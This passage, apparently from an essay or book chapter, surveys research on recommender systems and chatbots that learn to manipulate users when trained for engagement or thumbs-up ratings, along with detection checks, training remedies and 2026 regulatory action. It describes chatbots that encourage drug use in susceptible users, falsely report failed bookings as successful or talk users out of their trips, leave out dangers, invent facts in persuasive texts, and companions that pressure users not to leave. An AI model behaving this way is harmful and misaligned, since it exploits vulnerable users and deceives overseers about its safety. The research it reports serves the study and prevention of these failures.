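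A much cruder recommender, which picked ten articles at random and then recommended only the most successful source, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further reason to worry, because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that avoiding the harm would have meant losing few clicks.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for such effects before launch. They train a model on logs of past choices to forecast how users' tastes would change under a new recommender. They then compare the forecast tastes with "safe" ones, such as the users' original tastes or those they would develop with a random feed. The table shows how much value simulated users got from what they chose, judged by three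 sets of tastes.

| Recommender rewarded for | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement and safe changes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, what they then chose had slightly negative value. The third recommender avoided most of this, and did nearly as well when it trained on the forecasting model instead of the simulated users. Its engagement was 30 per cent lower than the second's, which the paper calls a slight loss. It was also lower than the first's, so a company that had adopted long-term training to raise engagement would lose the whole gain.

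These results all come from simulations whose designers made influence possible. They show that learning algorithms can find opportunities to influence users, but not how often those opportunities arise with real users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X provides some of the missing evidence, since switching to the ranked feed changed some people's political opinions and the accounts they followed. But the experiment can't show that X's system had learned to change people because doing so raised engagement. The changes may have been a side effect of showing popular posts.

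### Which influence is legitimate

A rule against changing people's preferences would forbid most useful advice. A doctor who persuades a patient to quit smoking changes what the patient wants. Krueger and colleagues accept changes that result from good arguments or evidence, but that exception is hard to turn into a rule a system can follow.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why some obvious rules fail when a system can change what its user wants. In one example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories. The recommender loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but seeing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100 points, so the recommender's total is positive after the third. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement add up users' reactions in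 much the same way.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one. A therapy chatbot that followed this rule could reinforce a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because the patient had endorsed them at the start.

We also can't tell from the numbers which version of Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. If the recommender offered piano lessons, which Bob hated at first and later loved, most people would call it a good teacher.

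The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should do when preferences change. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

One practical approach is to judge the means of influence as well as the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. By this standard, a doctor may give a true warning about smoking but may not invent a test result, even if either would get the patient to quit.

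Asking users whether they feel manipulated isn't enough to detect manipulation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and false claims of authority, but often mistook flattery and wordiness for ordinary chatbot behaviour. A minority accepted or even preferred some manipulative answers because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

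### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewarding thumbs-up ratings would teach a chatbot to manipulate people. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, a method called KTO made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO learns from ratings of single answers, which is the kind of feedback companies usually get from users.

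The experiment had four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Claim success, discourage the trip or ignore the error |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | Leave out the dangers |
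| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly learned an extreme form of sycophancy. The results in the booking and advice settings were closer to what the theory predicts. The booking chatbot protected its ratings by controlling what users knew, and the advice chatbot raised its ratings by changing what users did before they rated it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

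Few real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only some of the users susceptible. Background descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest suitable advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions distinguished the two groups without mentioning gullibility.

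The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why a small minority is enough. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt's rarity doesn't change the best response to it, though that response may take longer to learn.

Average scores can easily miss behaviour like this. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and a chatbot misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Standard tests may also lack the cues that trigger it. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

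Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add examples of safe and unsafe answers from existing datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But they improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer could mistakenly conclude that the model had become safe.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations it rated as harmful before each round of training. The team tried several versions, such as giving the judge written principles or a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead. The judge was another proxy, and it was worse at recognizing discouragement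 than lies.

The team also had a chatbot from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Would real users teach the same lesson?

All of these ratings came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues decided how those users would reward harm. Repeatedly deploying the chatbots to real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but reply that only a small minority of real users would need to give such ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

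Their reply supports the general concern more than it supports the figure of 2 per cent. The simulated susceptible users were easy to tell apart from the others and rewarded harm fairly consistently. Real susceptible users would probably rate less consistently, and many would never give feedback.

More recent evidence suggests that some real users reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

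In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but a rating they gave before then wouldn't reflect that regret.

The study is observational, so it can't show that training on ratings caused any of these answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, but it didn't mention targeting of susceptible users when it explained the model's flattery.

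### Competing for an audience

A model can also win people over by inventing facts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each choosing between two versions of a text, and training made the models more likely to write like the winning version. The models were instructed to remain truthful, and GPT-4o checked their texts for false or misleading claims. The table shows results for a method that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

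| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes some of them sound alarming. The "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of social media posts, while Llama's posts improved. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the paper's tables show these figures come from different models.

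The pattern is still worrying, because nobody rewarded the models for lying. Across these and two other kinds of harmful content (populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour), the rate rose in nine of ten comparisons. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain wasn't limited to simulated shoppers. The false claims may not explain this preference, since most pitches contained none.

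Competition could make such training hard to resist. A seller who refuses to use it may lose customers to one who does. If both use it, they may go back to splitting the customers evenly, but the additional false claims will remain.

### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when a user who was about to leave stays. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving.

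The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional pressure. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. (The paper's overall figure of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish.)

They then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

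| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It asks why the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| It says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In 75 per cent of the continued conversations that the researchers sampled, people said again that they wanted to leave. Rewarding a system for message counts would therefore reward it for provoking these protests. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so rewarding return visits instead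 might discourage the tactics.

The audit recorded the apps' replies but not how the companies had trained their models. Replies that pressured users to stay could have resulted from a reward for engagement, but also from a company's instructions or from romantic fiction in the training data. Chai had earlier tested reward models that favoured replies likely to keep users talking, yet of the five apps that used emotional pressure, its app did so least often.

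In longer relationships, the pressure can be more severe. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions begged for love and claimed to need the user's care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common this is, and users' accounts can't establish whether the companies intended it.

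Companies design some of the pressure on users themselves. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, counted 100 cases in which an app arranged users' choices against their interests, and found default settings of this kind in every app it covered. A company can find and change a default setting fairly easily, but if a model has learned from users' replies that pleading keeps people talking, the company may not discover this without reading the conversations.

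## Detecting the failure and correcting the reward

An evaluator can look for most of these failures with six checks. The first three can be done before launch, the next two need user data, and the last works only if the company will act on its staff's doubts.

### Checks before launch

The first step is to compare the proxy reward with a measure not used in training. Developers can save the model at several stages and have people compare each version's answers with the base model's without knowing which is which, then plot the reward and the win rate for each version. If the reward is still rising after the win rate has started to fall, training has gone too far, and the win rate's peak shows roughly where to stop. With 400 comparisons per version, the win rate's margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The judges should not be the people who supplied the training judgments.

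The next step is to read samples, some chosen at random and some with the highest scores, where undeserved reward tends to be more common. Reading reveals faults nobody has thought to measure, such as GPT-2's gibberish, copied summaries or a chatbot that says goodbye too soon. A random sample can easily miss rare faults, though.

The next check is to compare the outputs for different prompts to look for mode collapse. One simple measure is the chance that two random outputs fall into the same category. In the example with three story endings, that chance is 57 per cent for the base model and 98 per cent after training with a penalty coefficient β of 0.5. But at a β of 1 it is only 45 per cent, so variety seems to have improved on the base model, even though weddings have gone from 1 per cent of endings to 59 per cent. Counting particular events, such as weddings, would catch the problem at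 that stage.

### Checks on users

Splitting the results by user group can reveal harm that an average hides. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, misbehaved only with susceptible users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* points out that an average change of 1 per cent may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users. Diet videos may be harmless to most people but not to someone with an eating disorder. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a change affects nobody and a company tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant effect. A surprising result therefore needs confirming with new users.

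Launch tests typically last one or two weeks, but a long-run control group, which keeps the old system for months or years, reveals changes that help at first but do more harm later. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, this group was viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the control group after three months. Such groups raise an ethical problem, because Facebook's test left some people with a worse feed for two years. Like the feed experiments, they also miss any effect on the people who write the posts.

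Finally, someone who thinks the system behaves badly needs to be able to stop a launch without a metric that shows the problem. This is the only check that can catch a failure nobody has a test for. It might have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which some of OpenAI's testers had found slightly off. OpenAI later said it would block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests looked good. Some of these objections will be wrong and delay good products, so it helps to record them and check later how often they were right.

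### Staying close to the base model

The simplest repair is to limit how far training can move the model, with a KL penalty or early stopping. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how strict the limit needs to be. They argue that designers choose proxies with ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But in a simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway flowing freely while everyone behind them waited.

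Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the base model's behaviour. If *r* is positive, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the base model's rewards. Like KL divergence, χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures distance from the base model, but it penalizes rare outputs much more heavily. An output that training has made 100 times as probable counts as 99 in the average that defines χ² and as about 4.6 in the average that defines KL divergence.

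In the example with three endings, *r* is 0.69, and the formula gives these results:

| β | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in value | Actual change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.41 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| 1 | 2.21 | 33.8 | −0.62 | −0.56 |

The guarantee is close to the truth here, and it turns negative once weddings dominate the stories. But the developer has to estimate *r* from samples, and a sample of fifty stories will probably contain no wedding. Without one, reward and value are perfectly correlated, so the estimate of *r* would be 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

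Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the reward, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker. For systems that act over many steps, they compare both the choices each policy makes and the situations it ends up in. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy counted the cost of insulin, a policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy in each situation and still leave patients with dangerous glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single chatbot answer but can differ over a long conversation.

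The table gives the true reward in four tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on choices | χ² limit on situations and choices | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

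Either limit prevents disaster. In the insulin test, the new one achieves most of the possible gain. In the pandemic test, staying near the base policy gives up most of the possible gain. In the chatbot test, the difference between the two limits is smaller than the variation between training runs, so neither is clearly better. The table shows each method at the setting that scored best on the true reward, which a real developer can't see.

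Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well even under the least favorable reward function that has an assumed correlation *r* with the proxy. This improved worst-case results in simulations, but the developer still has to choose *r*.

All these methods use closeness to the base model as a proxy for safety. A policy can use all of its permitted divergence on a single exploit, and limiting divergence doesn't correct faults the base model already has. Even the "true" reward in the chatbot test was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that training could exploit it too.

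### Several rewards, and hard limits

A developer can also add rewards for whatever the first reward leaves out. If the developer uses a weighted sum of the rewards, a big enough gain in one can offset a loss in another, as when Meta's chatbot earned more hearts and became less helpful. To prevent this, the developer can set a hard limit, such as rejecting any version that breaks safety rules more often than the old one, however popular it is.

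Someone has to decide where to set the limit, and optimization then pushes the system up to it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement on average as they approach the limit of what Facebook allows, even from people who say afterwards that they didn't like them. If posts over the limit are banned, a ranker optimized for engagement will therefore tend to favour posts just short of it.

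Limits are harder to write for personal advice because there are no correct answers to check against. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let simulations of the people affected by the advice veto it. For example, when a user asks whether they can use AI to write their reviews of conference papers, the model lists the people with a stake in the answer, such as the papers' authors, and writes several answers. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each person, including the user, could accept each answer. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

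| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with Reddit posters whom readers judged in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides when each tells its own version of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap from human endorsement rates on general advice | 17.8% | 8.0% |

These improvements are large, but a model that blamed everybody would score perfectly on the first three tests, so the researchers also measured how often models wrongly blamed users. The veto is another proxy, because it records a language model's prediction of what a friend or colleague would accept. Some of the trained models began to answer as if they were that friend or colleague, describing their own hurt feelings, and needed an extra round of training to stop.

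The method also requires many judgments. With three other people and ten candidate answers, preparing the training data for one question takes 40.

### Surveys and ratings of quality

A feed operator can rank posts partly by predicted answers to survey questions, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. YouTube does this. The most active users dominate click data, and surveying a random sample of users avoids this problem. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

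Operators can also score posts for quality, using paid raters or a classifier. YouTube demoted trashy videos this way, and the results suggest that the loss of engagement can be temporary. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality scores raise long-term retention. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models did too, but the workshop found no clear public evidence for that.

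Predictions of survey answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the post with the highest predicted answer out of a thousand would, on average, have an actual answer only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. About a quarter of all posts do at least that well. Selecting more strictly on such a weak signal mostly favors posts whose predictions are too high.

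The wording of survey questions also matters. "Worth your time" is such a low standard that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones, which may be why YouTube has offered answers ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different questions until the answers support what it already wanted to do. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

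### Approval across opposed groups

Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by what users say they want can still favour attacks on the other side. *Bridging-based ranking* instead favours posts that opposed groups both approve of. Suppose 40 per cent of one party's supporters like an attack on the other party, and 2 per cent of the other party's supporters do. A report on a new hospital gets 18 and 15 per cent. If the parties are equal in size, the attack gets more approval in total, but the report ranks higher if each post is scored by its approval in the group that likes it less.

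In 2020 Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be better, by measures such as less bullying and more respectful language. Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, also favours notes rated well by people who usually disagree with each other. Its researchers reported that such notes were more helpful and better at correcting false beliefs.

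Stray and colleagues tested a version of this idea in one of their five feeds, which included political posts chosen to appeal to both parties. The reduction in affective polarization among the 1,433 people who got this feed was not statistically significant. They also spent significantly less time on X, while the other four feeds seemed to increase time spent there.

The two feeds that significantly reduced polarization, the one that demoted outrage and the one that added news, didn't select posts for cross-party approval. So the experiment offers more support for changing a feed's content in general than for ranking by cross-party approval. It also used a language model to guess which posts both parties would approve of, and real votes might have picked different ones.

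Optimizing heavily for shared approval could fill a feed with puppies, or with insults to a third group that both parties dislike. The operator also has to choose which groups count, and people could pretend to belong to both.

### Controls for users

Letting users control ranking avoids having to guess what they want, but at most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of people used any control other than following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

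One platform increased the use of controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find. Language models may also help by letting people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. People would still have to make the effort to say what they want.

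Even rare complaints can improve everyone's feed if a model learns to predict them. Facebook did this with the small X that hides a post, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. But once a complaint affects what other people see, people have a reason to manipulate it. Groups already report posts they disagree with in order to bury them, so some platforms cap the effect of reports or score how trustworthy each user's reports are, though that score is also a proxy.

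### Training for longer-term welfare

The most ambitious fix is to reward the model for how users fare after the conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the model carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and they could always overrule it.

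One of their examples is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the truth. Ratings of single answers would not penalize this pattern.

They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping people consider another perspective. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third surveys people days or weeks later and favours conversations that left them with less regret or greater clarity.

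A system could exploit any of these. A chatbot rewarded for encouraging perspective-taking might ask "How do you think she feels?" in every reply, as Jaques and colleagues' bot asked a question every turn. The outcome predictor is another reward model and has the usual weaknesses of one. Follow-up surveys are harder to exploit, but a chatbot could still reduce regret by keeping people from discovering their mistakes. The people it harmed most may also not answer the survey.

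Welfare is also very hard to measure. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000 in each. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being after six months. A test on this scale can compare two finished systems, but it can't identify which of two million replies deserved a reward.

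Anderson and colleagues address the objections that such training would be intrusive and paternalistic. They want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect little data, and they point out that engagement measures already shape people's lives without similar scrutiny. They also concede that an opt-in mode can still steer people through its defaults and labels.

They have not yet trained a model this way. For now, delayed surveys are probably more useful for testing than for training. If a company asks people a month later whether they regret following a chatbot's advice, and keeps the answers out of the reward, it has an independent measure for the first of the six checks.

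### Courts and regulators

Companies may not make these repairs if they cost users or revenue. In 2026, regulators and courts began to treat the pursuit of engagement itself as a possible breach of the law. On 6 February, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalized recommender. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture rather than at illegal content, data protection or competition.

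The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A company optimizing for engagement would count the same numbers as success. The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wants the company to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a fine could reach 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

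On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which calls the legal basis contestable. On 6 November, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on TikTok's recommender itself. It objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more people interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. TikTok rejected these findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). None of the three findings is a final decision.

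In the United States, most of the pressure has come through lawsuits. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict. In August, a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers and adopt safety measures for young users, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026).

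Days later, a federal appeals court allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits over addictive design to go ahead against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) reports that the court rejected the companies' defence under Section 230, the law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies caused the alleged harm. The court also refused to halt claims by 29 state attorneys general, according to MediaPost's *Meta, TikTok Must Face State 'Addiction' Claims, Appeals Court Says* (2026).

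The same month, a judge declined to block SB 976, a California law on addictive feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered a personalized feed for minors a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than free speech. That description fits the predictions in a feed better than the weights, which the company chooses.
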